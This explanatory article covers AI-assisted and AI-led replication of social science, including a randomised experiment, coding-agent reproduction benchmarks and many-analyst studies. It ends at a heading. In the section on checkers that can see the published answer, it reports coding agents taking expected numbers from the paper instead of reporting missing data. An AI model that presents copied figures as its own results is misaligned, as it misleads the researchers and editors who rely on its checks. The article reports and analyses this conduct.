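FabScore checks a paper against its code, so it would not flag a bad merge that the paper describes accurately. People who also have the data might catch the error, and an AI assistant might help them. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment in 2024, published as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They gave 288 researchers published papers with known coding errors. Some teams worked without AI, some had ChatGPT's help, and some worked almost entirely through ChatGPT.

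### What each team could use

The organisers held seven one-day events called AI replication games. Participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked in 103 teams of about three. The organisers randomly assigned 33 teams to be human-only, 35 to be AI-assisted and 35 to be AI-led. Each team received an article, its appendix and its replication package and, from the second event on, pictures of the results to reproduce. Teams had seven hours to reproduce those results, list any coding errors and run two robustness checks. All participants became co-authors of the study, regardless of how well their team did.

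Human-only teams couldn't use any AI tool. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article or look at the data or code. They had to upload the material to ChatGPT where possible and rely on its summaries and instructions. The organisers trusted them to follow this rule.

The replication packages used R or Stata, two statistical programs, whereas ChatGPT's built-in tool ran Python. If ChatGPT couldn't run an analysis, an AI-led team could run it on their own computer, but only with code that ChatGPT supplied. The team could change only the file paths and software settings. ChatGPT also limited upload sizes, to about 50 megabytes for a spreadsheet. These teams were therefore passing files and messages to a chatbot, which is much clumsier than using a coding agent that opens the files itself.

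The available models were mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's early reasoning model, o1-preview, was available at the last three events but couldn't process files. The results for the two AI arms are now mostly of historical interest, but the human-only results haven't become outdated in the same way.

### The errors in the papers

The 12 papers came from the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science. The organisers selected papers with errors that the institute knew about but hadn't made public, because information about published errors might already have been available to ChatGPT. The institute's ordinary replication games allow more preparation than the AI games did. Teams choose a study about three weeks ahead and get to know its data and code before the event, according to a separate *Nature* paper by Brodeur and others (2026).

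Every paper therefore contained errors, and every team knew it was supposed to find some. The experiment can't show how often a team would have reported errors in a paper that had none.

The original authors made some errors while preparing the data, such as incorrect merges, badly defined variables and inconsistent sample restrictions. Other errors were in the analysis, where the code used different control variables or standard errors from those in the article. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), an earlier working paper on the experiment, describes several of these errors.

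One article examined whether arrests and convictions deter terrorism in 28 European Union countries. It said that its outcome was the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of attacks per person, a transformation that resembles a logarithm but also works for zero:

IHS(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1)), so IHS(0) = ln(1) = 0

A country without attacks must therefore score exactly zero, but such countries had positive scores in the dataset. A checker could find this error by listing the scores of all countries with no attacks. Finding it takes some mathematics, but the article and data contain everything else needed.

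The same dataset had a second error that was harder to see. Its source covered only EU members, and the authors entered zero attacks for the years before a country joined instead of marking the figures as missing. Suppose a country had two attacks every year and joined halfway through a four-year study. The dataset would show 0, 0, 2, 2, as if terrorism had begun when the country joined. A zero entered for a missing figure looks the same as a real zero, so a checker has to know what the source covers to find the error.

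An article on housing discrimination used a variable for whether a person was "of color", which the code set to zero for people recorded as either white or "other". The analysis also adjusted for differences between cities using their names as typed, with spelling mistakes and inconsistent capital letters. A program that treats "Chicago" and "chicago" as two cities will adjust for them separately. The published tables might not look odd, but a list of the distinct city names would show the problem.

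Another error was a many-to-many merge in place of a many-to-one merge. Suppose a researcher wants to add facts about firms to a file of workers, and one firm appears twice in the firm file by mistake. A many-to-one merge stops with an error message because each worker should match only one firm. A many-to-many merge runs anyway and can enter that firm's workers twice. Brodeur and colleagues suggest AI-led teams struggled with such errors because the code is technically valid and only someone who knows the merge's purpose can tell it is wrong.

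### What the teams found

The organisers called an error major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested, for example by changing the main variable. Minor errors, such as a missing software package, were usually easy to fix and did not affect the claims.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them, among successful teams | 82 | 93 | 180 |
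| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. The 33 human-only teams reported 56 major errors in total, the 35 AI-assisted teams reported 26, and the AI-led teams reported 8.

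The contrast may arise because a team rerunning code knows it has succeeded when its numbers match the published ones, but gets no such signal when it overlooks a bad merge. ChatGPT could help a team fix a broken file path and reproduce a table without anyone reading the code that cleaned the data. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Even the human-only teams missed most of the errors. Across all three arms, the average team missed 84.6% of the known errors in its paper. The differences between arms that Brodeur and colleagues report imply miss rates of roughly 78% for human-only teams, 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams. The researchers had the data and code and knew there were errors to find. The institute's earlier teams had weeks to prepare, which may be one reason they found errors that these teams missed.

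The evidence that ChatGPT made its users worse at finding errors is also weaker than it looks from the averages. The gap in major errors found between human-only and AI-assisted teams has a p-value of 0.049 in a simple comparison, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.006 after adjustment for the event, the software and the team's experience. In the working paper, the gap appeared only among teams using Stata, and only 15 of the 33 human-only teams used it. The share of known errors missed differed by about four percentage points between the two groups, which could easily be chance.

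The counts themselves changed between the two versions of the study, although the teams were the same:

| Errors found per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, 2025 version | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Major, 2026 version | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor, 2025 version | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Minor, 2026 version | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For major errors, the arms ranked in the same order in both versions. For minor errors, the human-only teams led in the first version and the AI-assisted teams in the second. Deciding what counts as an error and how serious it is evidently takes judgement, even when the assessors know the papers well.

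### Errors in preparing the data

Brodeur and colleagues also sorted the errors by where they occurred. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed to it before the experiment. For each type of error, the table gives the adjusted difference in errors found per team, compared with human-only teams.

| Type of error | AI-assisted | p-value | AI-led | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
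| Preparing the data and analysis | −0.002 | 0.993 | −0.41 | 0.165 |
| Regression analysis | −0.60 | 0.072 | −0.89 | 0.007 |
| Copying results into the article | −0.34 | 0.318 | −0.65 | 0.034 |

For data preparation errors, the category closest to data construction, neither difference is statistically significant. AI-assisted teams found almost exactly as many of these errors as human-only teams did, so their shortfall was mostly in the regression analysis. The experiment provides no evidence that using ChatGPT did any harm in the data preparation category.

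This result doesn't show that the arms were equally good either. Teams found an average of only 0.79 errors of this type. The 95% confidence interval for AI-assisted teams runs from 0.53 fewer errors than human-only teams to 0.53 more, so a large difference in either direction is possible. AI-led teams found an estimated 0.41 fewer errors than human-only teams, about half the overall average, with an interval from 0.99 fewer to 0.17 more. With about 34 teams in each arm and so few errors found, the study could have missed a real difference. The category may also mix bad merges with trivial problems in setting up the analysis.

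AI-led teams were also significantly worse at finding copying mistakes, such as a coefficient printed as 0.034 when the code gives −0.034. Spotting one takes no knowledge of social science, but it does require output from the code, and 22 of the 35 AI-led teams never managed to reproduce their results. Many of them probably never got far enough for their understanding of the data to matter. This is evidence against the idea that AI-led teams failed mainly because data errors require an understanding of the researchers' intentions.

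### Explanations for the AI teams' results

In the working paper, Brodeur and colleagues suggested that AI-assisted teams might have relied on ChatGPT too much. When they split these teams in half by number of prompts sent, the half that sent fewer had found more errors. In the published version, however, the teams that used ChatGPT less found fewer major and minor errors. None of the published differences is significant at the 5% level, and teams chose how much to use ChatGPT. The comparison no longer supports the suggestion that teams relied on ChatGPT too much, though they may have done so.

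AI-assisted teams with more experience using AI tools found their first errors sooner, though the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p-values of 0.067 and 0.070). The experience may have helped, but it wasn't randomly assigned, so the more experienced teams may have differed in other ways.

Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between the arms in the number of false reports. They conclude that the AI-led teams' main problem was failing to find errors, rather than wasting time on errors ChatGPT had invented. But because these teams also found few real errors, about half of the errors they reported were false, compared with about a fifth for human-only teams, on a rough calculation from the published averages. The figure for AI-led teams is very uncertain, but someone acting on their lists would want to check each item.

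In April 2025, the researchers held six focus groups with 25 of the participants. People from AI-led teams described long debugging loops, growing frustration and a model that confidently gave wrong answers or lost track of long material. AI-assisted participants had used ChatGPT for small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and made the conceptual decisions themselves. They felt it had made them faster, but AI-assisted teams took 11 minutes longer on average than human-only teams, a difference that could be due to chance.

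The participants already knew the main results when they joined these discussions. Those from human-only teams thought their own approach was best for finding major errors, but they may have been repeating what they had read. Brodeur and colleagues treat the discussions as a source of possible explanations, not as independent evidence.

Effort could also have differed between the arms. Researchers working without AI may have felt that their own skill was being tested, while others may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT. The study raises this possibility but has no measure of effort that could test it.

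### Tests with newer models

Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what a purpose-built system could do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that coding agents have since become much better at rerunning published analyses. That doesn't necessarily make them good at finding silent data errors. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), for example, tests AI repairs on 130 cases made by inserting faults such as wrong file paths and missing packages into the code of five papers. Such faults usually stop the program and so alert the agent to a problem, but a many-to-many merge gives no such warning.

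Newer models can find some silent errors when they have instructions to compare with the code. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used language models to audit a set of data-analysis tasks in biology. One task was to calculate the correlation between gene length and average expression, but the program that produced the official answer first removed some genes with a filter that the instructions didn't mention. This undisclosed exclusion is much like the ones in the Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet.

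Human experts had already corrected 24 problems in 17 of these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model, exactly identified 13 of them, and five models together identified 20. A language model decided which findings matched the known problems. The results suggest a clear advance on the AI-led teams of 2024. However, the tasks were much smaller than a full replication package, and these figures measure only recall.

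Adding more models or more readings usually increases false alarms as well as detections. Dong tested this on short, general-purpose programs. One reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Eight readings caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Pooling 20 readings from three groups of models caught 48.2% of the defective programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. The defects had already survived a set of visible tests, so they were harder to find than average.

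The written instructions didn't clearly rule out many of the missed defects. Three groups of models had missed 57 defects, and for 44 of them, two AI raters agreed that the instructions didn't settle what the program should return. Dong added this analysis afterwards, and one of the raters was the agent that had run the research, so the figure is only suggestive. But it fits the problem with the "other" category in the housing study, where a checker needs to know whom the researchers meant to count.

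Dong also found that an auditor can do badly when it isn't told what a piece of code is for. In a test on scientific programs, the auditor first saw the whole research problem, but each program had to solve only one step of it. Over eight readings, it flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that one step didn't solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step, these figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. The same auditor caught just under half of the planted faults in the data tables and flagged only 2.9% of the clean tables.

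Queen and colleagues ran a small test of people searching for planted errors, which is the closest thing to a new human trial. The share of reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high among people with the full records and an AI agent as among people with only the paper and code. Unlike the AI-led teams of 2024, those with the agent could question it, and it opened the records itself. Access to the records alone may explain part of the gap.

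Brodeur and Barbarioli, two organisers of the 2024 games, now argue for much wider use of AI in checking research. In *The Replication Engine*, they write that modern language models can identify subtle errors that escape human review. The most direct test of that claim would be to repeat the games with coding agents, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat. It would need new papers, because some of the original errors have been public in the working paper since January 2025, and a newer model may have learned about them in training.

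## Coding agents that re-run published social science

In the replication games of 2024, 37% of the AI-led teams reproduced the published results. Coding agents did much better on similar work in three studies from 2026, but they received different materials in each study, so the success rates measure different abilities.

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) gave their system the paper along with its original data and code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* presents SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks in which agents normally get the data and code but not the paper. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) withheld the code and results and had agents write the analysis from a description of the methods.

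| Study | What the agent had | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Yang | Paper, data and authors' code | All main coefficients matched for 237 of 251 papers with usable packages |
| SocSci-Repro-Bench | Data and authors' code | 93.4% of tasks correct for Claude Code, 62.1% for Codex |
| Kohler and colleagues | Data and a description of the methods | 78% to 91% of coefficients had the right sign |

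### Running the authors' code

The February version of Xu and Yang's study covered 92 political science papers that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating cause and effect. One of them is about whether the size of polling stations affects vote buying in Colombia. Station size could be related to vote buying for other reasons, so the paper uses differences in size that result from a maximum set by the election authorities.

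In Xu and Yang's system, a Claude model chooses which step to run next and diagnoses any step that fails. Fixed scripts do all the statistical calculation. When a new kind of failure appears, the model proposes a repair, and a person reviews it before it becomes a rule for later runs.

The system succeeded from start to finish on 80 of the 92 papers (87%). The data and code for the other 12 were no longer online, but the system succeeded on those too once Xu and Yang supplied copies they had saved earlier.

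That 100% is partly because the researchers developed and tested the system on the same papers, adding rules as failures appeared. An early version succeeded on only about 63% of them. For the 25 papers the researchers hadn't already reproduced by hand, the February version also checked only whether a recalculation matched the results of the papers' original code, not whether those results matched the printed article.

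The March version is a broader test. Xu and Yang sampled 384 of the 3,464 quantitative articles that three leading political science journals published from 2010 to 2025. The system ran all the code and compared every coefficient in the main regression tables with the printed value, after rounding. Of the 384 papers, 109 had no public package and 24 depended on restricted data. The system fully reproduced 237 of the other 251 (94.4%).

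Most failures were therefore not caused by the agent or by mistakes in the code. The share that reproduced fully, weighted to represent all 3,464 articles, rose from 29.6% before the journals tightened their data-sharing rules in 2015 or 2016 to 79.8% afterwards.

Xu and Yang also classified the 14 papers that had usable packages but didn't fully reproduce. In six, the package lacked data or code that a main table needed, and in another a data file was unreadable. Four didn't fully reproduce because of the system's limits, such as failing to work out how the authors had transformed their estimates before printing them. In one paper, old code kept crashing and the system could only partly repair it, and in another the system couldn't tell which output belonged to which table. Only one paper had code that ran properly but produced different coefficients from the printed ones.

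The system repaired nine other packages well enough to reproduce them fully. Most of these lacked an add-on program or used outdated commands. In one, the script used a column name that didn't appear in the data.

### Answering questions without the paper

SocSci-Repro-Bench is designed to measure the agents' ability separately from the quality of the packages. The code for 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication was run by hand three times, and only results that matched the published ones every time were kept. The benchmark's 211 tasks are based on these results, and include reporting a coefficient to three decimal places and naming the measure with the highest coefficient in a figure.

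Another ten tasks are impossible because the package lacks the necessary data. For example, the package for a study of cheating in online surveys includes the German sample but not the American one. An agent asked what share of American respondents cheated should answer "No Data", an option given in the question.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the 221 tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 35.8% of the papers. In the main results, both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks, though a later passage gives 90% for Codex.

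People had already run the code successfully, so the agents made the errors here. Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of tasks, often because it couldn't install a missing package or change a file path that worked only on the author's computer. Its accuracy on the remaining tasks was 75.5%, so these software problems explain only part of the gap. Codex scored 47.2% with the prompt that Claude Code used, and reached 62.1% only after the researchers added advice on fixing such problems.

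The agents don't seem to have relied much on memory of the papers. The researchers removed titles, saved results and authors' names from the packages, and Claude Code could correctly identify the title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of papers. Each agent also did about as well on papers published after its training data ended as on earlier ones.

In a separate test, the agents had to infer each study's research questions from the anonymised data and code. Claude Code recovered 73.5% of the questions listed by human annotators, but found all of them for only a third of the papers. Agents can evidently learn a good deal about a study's purpose this way, though perhaps not enough to decide whether someone should have been in the sample.

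### Rewriting the analysis from a description

Kohler and colleagues used 48 economics and political science papers whose results the Institute for Replication had reproduced. A language model wrote a description of each paper's methods without any results, and another blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agent received the description, the empty tables and the least processed data available in the package. It had to write a Python program to fill in each table.

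The researchers tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 in seven combinations of model and agent software. The best combination, GPT-5.4 running in the program OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced. The worst, GPT-5.4 in another program, got 78% right. Guessing that every coefficient was positive would have been right 68% of the time. GPT-5.4 used far more computation and read many more files in OpenCode than in the other program, which may explain part of the gap.

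Over 80% of the best agent's coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. That standard is easy to meet when the original estimate is imprecise. If a paper reports an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1, anything from about 0.04 to 3.96 counts as a match. By a stricter measure, which required the average cell in a table to be within about 2% of the original, the best agents reproduced only a little over a fifth of tables. These figures also exclude results the agents failed to produce, including about 18% of coefficients on average.

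Kohler and colleagues had another agent trace the differences to their causes. The most common cause was that the original paper left out a necessary detail or contradicted its own code. The agents' own mistakes came second, though they were a fairly small share for the strongest agents. Missing data and faults in the extracted descriptions accounted for many of the rest. A language model made these attributions, so the exact shares are uncertain.

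Two papers didn't explain how their data recorded support for the Democratic Party. In one dataset the code for Democrats was 200, but Claude Code assumed it was 100. In the other, codes A4 and A5 meant support for the Democrats, but Claude Code chose A1 and A2. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode guessed correctly both times. Both agents lacked the same details, but only Claude Code's results suffered, so the number of errors blamed on a paper depends partly on which agent reads it.

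The agents weren't entirely consistent either. Kohler and colleagues ran two of them three times on the same 20 papers. The grades for more than 80% of tables changed by at most one step on a five-step scale, but the team reports that about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. One failed attempt to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence against the paper.

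### When the checker can see the answer

SocSci-Repro-Bench also repeated its test with the published paper in the folder. In a further version, it told the agents to explore other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the published ones.

| What the agent received | Claude Code: all tasks | Codex: all tasks | Claude Code: impossible tasks | Codex: impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
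| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and the instruction to match it | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Giving the agents the original paper slightly improved overall accuracy and made Codex less likely to get stuck. But on tasks that were impossible because data were missing, Claude Code fell from a perfect score to 19 correct answers out of 30 across three runs. In the other 11 cases, it did not report the missing data. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, the agents tended to take the expected number from the original paper instead.

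Only the impossible tasks can reveal that an agent copied a number from the paper. On the other 211, copying a number earns the same mark as calculating it. Some of the improvement in overall accuracy could therefore come from copying, and the totals can't show how much.

The researchers blame the instruction to match the paper for the lower scores on impossible tasks in the last row. Codex did score much lower when told to match the published results. But Claude Code scored slightly lower without the instruction, so access to the paper was enough to lower its score. Ten tasks are too few to estimate either effect precisely, but even a handful of invented results is a serious fault in a checker.

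Claude Code and Codex both answered every question correctly on 28 social science packages from CORE-Bench, an older benchmark, when they could see the papers' titles and authors. When the researchers removed this information, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude Code and 76.5% for Codex. The researchers suspect that the agents had used the identifying details to retrieve or infer answers. In early trials of their own system, Kohler and colleagues found that agents often copied the published results when they could see them.

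A checker should record its own estimate before it sees the published one, and a separate program should compare the two. Kohler and colleagues came close to this by masking the results, blocking access to the original files and searching the agents' programs for numbers that were typed in rather than calculated. Xu and Yang instead gave their system the paper but used fixed scripts to calculate every estimate, which gives the language model less opportunity to insert the expected answer.

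A check on data construction depends on knowing whom the researchers meant to study. Masking only the paper's results keeps that information, while hiding the whole paper would remove it. Masking the results won't help, though, if the paper's description is vague or wrong.

A published number can also be useful evidence that a repair is correct. When Xu and Yang's system corrected the column name in a broken script, the repaired code reproduced the paper's coefficients. A wrong column would probably not have matched them all. But a match is weaker evidence if the agent can keep changing the analysis until something fits.

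### The case for re-running

Once Xu and Yang's system had the materials, it re-ran a typical paper in less than ten minutes. Their earlier project on 67 instrumental-variable papers had taken about four years, while the system processed an enlarged set of 92 within days.

The result of a rerun is also unusually definite. Scientists who grade AI reviews often disagree about how much a criticism matters, but anyone can see whether the code reproduces a published coefficient of 0.18. A successful rerun rules out invented table entries and copying mistakes in the results it covers, and confirms that the deposited code can produce them. Editors can then spend their time on questions that a rerun can't settle.

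Such checks may also improve papers before publication. Reproduction rates rose sharply around the time the political science journals began requiring authors to deposit data and, later, checking that the code worked. Other research habits changed over the same years, so the timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the improvement, but a paper is hard to reproduce without its data.

### What a matched number leaves open

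Benchmarks for coding agents usually treat the original study's data and code as correct. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) criticises CORE-Bench for taking the output of that code as the right answer. The developers of SocSci-Repro-Bench did compare the output with the published results, but their comparison, like FabScore's, misses any error present in both. If they had included the payroll study, an agent that restored the missing worker and reported −3.5 would have been marked wrong.

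Many replication packages don't contain the material needed to find errors made in cleaning the data. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) describes a mass reproduction project, led by Abel Brodeur's Institute for Replication, in which researchers examined 110 articles from 12 leading journals, all of which required authors to share data and code. Nearly all the packages held cleaned data and the analysis code, but only about 30% also included the raw data and the code that cleaned it. For the rest, even a perfect agent could only start from the cleaned data.

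The researchers reproduced the published results about 85% of the time, after fixing file paths and installing missing software. They found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting those minor problems. If 15% of papers didn't reproduce and 25% contained an error, at least 10% reproduced despite containing one. The serious errors included large numbers of duplicated observations and a treatment variable with the wrong labels.

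The true error rate is probably higher, because the teams may have missed some errors and often had no raw data to inspect. Rewriting the analysis code can expose errors that rerunning it would repeat. Researchers rewrote the code for different statistical software in 23 cases and found major differences in three and minor ones in ten.

Kohler and colleagues' agents could in principle make the same kind of discovery. They had to choose rows and define variables themselves, which is closer to data construction than running existing code. If an agent follows the paper and gets a different result, the original code may contain a mistake, the paper may have left out a detail, or the agent may have guessed wrong. Someone still has to find out which of these caused the difference.

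In the mass reproduction project's robustness checks, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. The median effect was almost the same size as the original. Results varied with the kind of choice:

| What the teams changed | Significant results that held |
|---|---|
| Control variables | 78% |
| Main explanatory variable | 78% |
| Sample | 64% |
| Outcome variable | 45% |

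Changing the sample or the definition of the outcome, both part of data construction, overturned results more often than changing the control variables did. But the teams picked their own checks, and the figure for outcome variables comes from only 96 tests, all in economics. Changing the main explanatory variable is often a construction choice too, and results held as often after that change as they did with different controls. The pattern is suggestive, but it gives good reason to look beyond the code that produces the final table.

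Access to raw data or cleaning code made no clear difference to how often results held. Errors in data cleaning may rarely change a paper's conclusions, or the teams may not have used the extra files much. Teams with more coding experience found that fewer results held, so a less experienced team might have judged the same paper more favorably.

### Testing claims on new data

A result can pass all these checks and still fail when someone collects new data. SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested claims from social science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Its researchers tried to replicate 164 studies and got the original result in only about half, The New York Times (2026) reported. When they reran the original code on the original data for 143 papers, about 9% of the results were completely different. The two tests didn't cover the same set of papers,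 but the gap is much too large for a successful rerun to count as a replication.

A finding can fail to replicate on new data even if the original dataset contained no errors. The first result may have been a fluke, or the effect may differ between groups of people.

The mass reproduction project found a much higher success rate than SCORE, 87%, when its teams brought in new data, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The project's new data included later rounds of the same surveys, which may share the original's questions and methods, while some SCORE teams recruited new participants and reran the experiments. The papers also came from different years and journals.

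SCORE originally aimed to build AI systems that could predict which studies would hold up, without the cost of repeating them. Those systems did somewhat better than chance but weren't reliable enough to use on their own. Human experts correctly predicted the outcomes of about three-quarters of 132 replications. SCORE began in 2019, so its results are a poor guide to how well current models could predict replications.

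## One hundred and fifty agents given the same market data

Re-running a study's code repeats any mistake in its dataset. Another way to check the study is to give other analysts the raw records and the research question and have them build the dataset again. In the payroll example, someone who kept all eight workers would get −3.5 instead of +2, and comparing the two files would show that the difference came from the merge. But this works only if at least one of the new analysts makes a different choice from the original researcher.

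### Economists rebuilding two published studies

Huntington-Klein, Arenas and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of hidden researcher decisions in applied microeconomics*, had twelve economists redo simplified versions of two published analyses, producing seven rebuilds of each. One analysis tested whether laws that keep pupils in school until 16 reduce teenage births, using US census records from 1940 to 1980. The other tested whether American men become more likely to work for themselves at 65, when most qualify for public health insurance and no longer need an employer's. The economists were given the question, the data source and the basic idea for isolating the effect, but prepared the data and chose the statistical model themselves.

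No two rebuilds of the same analysis had the same sample size.

| | Schooling and teenage births | Health insurance and self-employment |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest sample | 831,189 and 4,271,245 | 1,628 and 156,533 |
| Lowest and highest estimate, in percentage points | −2.3 and +2.5 | +2.3 and +19.1 |

Big differences in sample size didn't always matter. In the health insurance analysis, the instructions asked for men observed in the month they turned 65, but four rebuilds used a wider age range, in one case from 54 to 76. Two of the four economists had misread the instructions, and the other two thought a wider range was better. Even so, six of the seven estimates fell between 2.3 and 5.0 points.

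Small differences were more troubling in the schooling analysis. The rebuilds with the lowest and highest estimates had samples of 1,664,643 and 1,640,645 women. The organisers read the code for both line by line and found no obvious difference in how the economists had built the samples. Yet when they ran the same simple model on both datasets, it gave −1.6 points for one and +1.8 for the other. If both analyses had been published, the papers would probably have described the data preparation identically.

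In Huntington-Klein and colleagues' study, neither a shared model nor a shared dataset was enough to make the economists agree. Using the same model on all seven schooling datasets reduced the variation in the estimates by only about 12%, measured by squared distance from the average, and so did using one dataset with all seven models. These figures are calculated from the estimates printed in the paper's tables, which don't support the reductions of 84% and 83% that the paper reports.

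### One task in three rounds

In a much larger study, *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) tried to separate data preparation from the other choices. They had 146 research teams do the same task three times. The teams all used the same national survey to estimate how DACA, a 2012 programme that lets some immigrants who came to the United States as children stay and work, affected the chance that eligible people worked full-time.

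In the first round, teams could design the study as they liked. In the second, the organisers defined who counted as affected by the programme and who belonged in the comparison group, but teams still had to find them in the survey data. In the third, the organisers supplied a cleaned file with both groups already marked. The table shows disagreement as the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results. The weighted version gives more precise estimates more weight.

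| | Free choice | Shared design | Shared design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of estimates, weighted (points) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range of estimates, unweighted (points) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Median estimate, unweighted (points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Interquartile range of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |

The estimates moved slightly further apart under the shared design, although the organisers had expected it to bring them closer together. Only a minority of teams selected the affected group exactly as instructed. For example, the rules required people to have arrived before they turned 16, but 21 teams also included those who arrived at 16. Four teams selected non-veterans where the rules called for veterans, perhaps because the survey codes non-veterans as 1 and veterans as 2.

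Teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get larger effects, close to those most teams found in the third round. The others mostly stayed near the first-round results. A majority vote in the second round would therefore have favored the teams that built the group incorrectly.

The drop from 4.0 to 2.4 points suggests that data cleaning caused much of the disagreement, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The fall in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant, and a few extreme results remained even with the cleaned file, including one of −81 points and one of +65. Every team also did the rounds in the same order, so practice may have helped. The sample sizes matched in the third round because every team had the same file, so they would have matched even if the organisers had made a mistake in it.

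### The spread among the agents

Studies like these are expensive. The 2025 organisers offered $2,000 to each of up to 200 participants, and about half of those eligible never finished. AI agents make the same kind of exercise much cheaper. The whole experiment in Gao and Xiao's *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026) cost $1,558. They gave 150 Claude Code agents the same records of trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The records came from the New York Stock Exchange's trade and quote database, covered 2015 to 2024 and had more than 7 billion rows. One hundred agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6.

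The agents had to say whether each of six features of the market had changed over the decade. For each feature, an agent chose a way to measure it, calculated the average change per year and wrote a report. The agents worked in sealed environments and couldn't see one another's files.

| What the agents measured | Median change per year | Interquartile range (points) | Choice that explained most of the spread |
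|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Which measure to use, and whether to ignore its sign |
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or original units |
| Realised spread (the part of the gap that traders offering those prices keep) | +4.75% | 5.28 | How much weight to give large trades |
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares |
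| Volatility within the day | +3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or original units |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which measure to use |

All 150 agents found that the quoted spread had fallen, and they nearly agreed on how fast. The instructions defined that measure precisely. The agents differed widely on trading volume and price impact, which the instructions left open to interpretation. The instructions also defined the realised spread but didn't specify whether a trade of 10,000 shares should count for more than a trade of 100, so agents could still calculate it differently.

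### Two meanings of trading volume

One unstated choice reversed the conclusion about trading volume. Ninety agents measured the value of the shares traded each day and found that it grew by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted the shares traded and found that the number fell by about 4.6% a year.

Both groups were right, because the price of SPY rose a great deal over the decade. In round, invented numbers, suppose that 100 million shares change hands on a typical day at $200 each, and ten years later 60 million do so at $500:

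100 million × $200 = $20 billion

60 million × $500 = $30 billion

The number of shares traded falls by 40% while their dollar value rises by 50%. Someone measuring how much money flows through the market should use dollars, and someone measuring how often ownership changes hands might prefer shares. If an abstract reports only that "trading volume rose", readers can't see that the result depends on this choice.

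Agents that chose the same measure got nearly the same results. The interquartile range was 0.25 points among those using dollars and 0.11 among those using shares, and the choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the volume results. The median of +5.84% in the table therefore reflects how many agents picked dollars. If 16 of the 90 agents that picked dollars had picked shares instead, the median would have been negative.

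This is a choice about data construction because it defines the variable under study. Most of the agents' other data decisions were similar. All the agents used regular trading hours, and 85% did nothing about extreme values. The experiment is therefore a better test of how agents define variables than of how they merge files or exclude cases.

### Habits of the two models

Agents running on the two Claude models tended to use different measures. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which shows whether one price movement helps to predict the next. All 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio, which tests the same idea by comparing price movements over short and long intervals. Sonnet agents split evenly between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares, while 80% of Opus agents used dollars.

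When 50 Opus agents all choose the variance ratio, they don't provide 50 separate judgements in its favour, because someone who knew the first few choices could have predicted the rest.

All 150 agents also fitted a straight-line trend to their measure or its logarithm. Gao and Xiao had modelled their experiment on a project in which Albert Menkveld and colleagues gave European futures data to 164 human teams. In that project, 58% of the teams calculated the change from each period to the next, which no agent did. The comparison is loose, because the data and most of the questions differed, and the example in the agents' instructions may have made them more likely to choose a trend line. Still, a check that relied on these agents would not have tried the method that most of the human teams used.

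### Review, exposure and imitation

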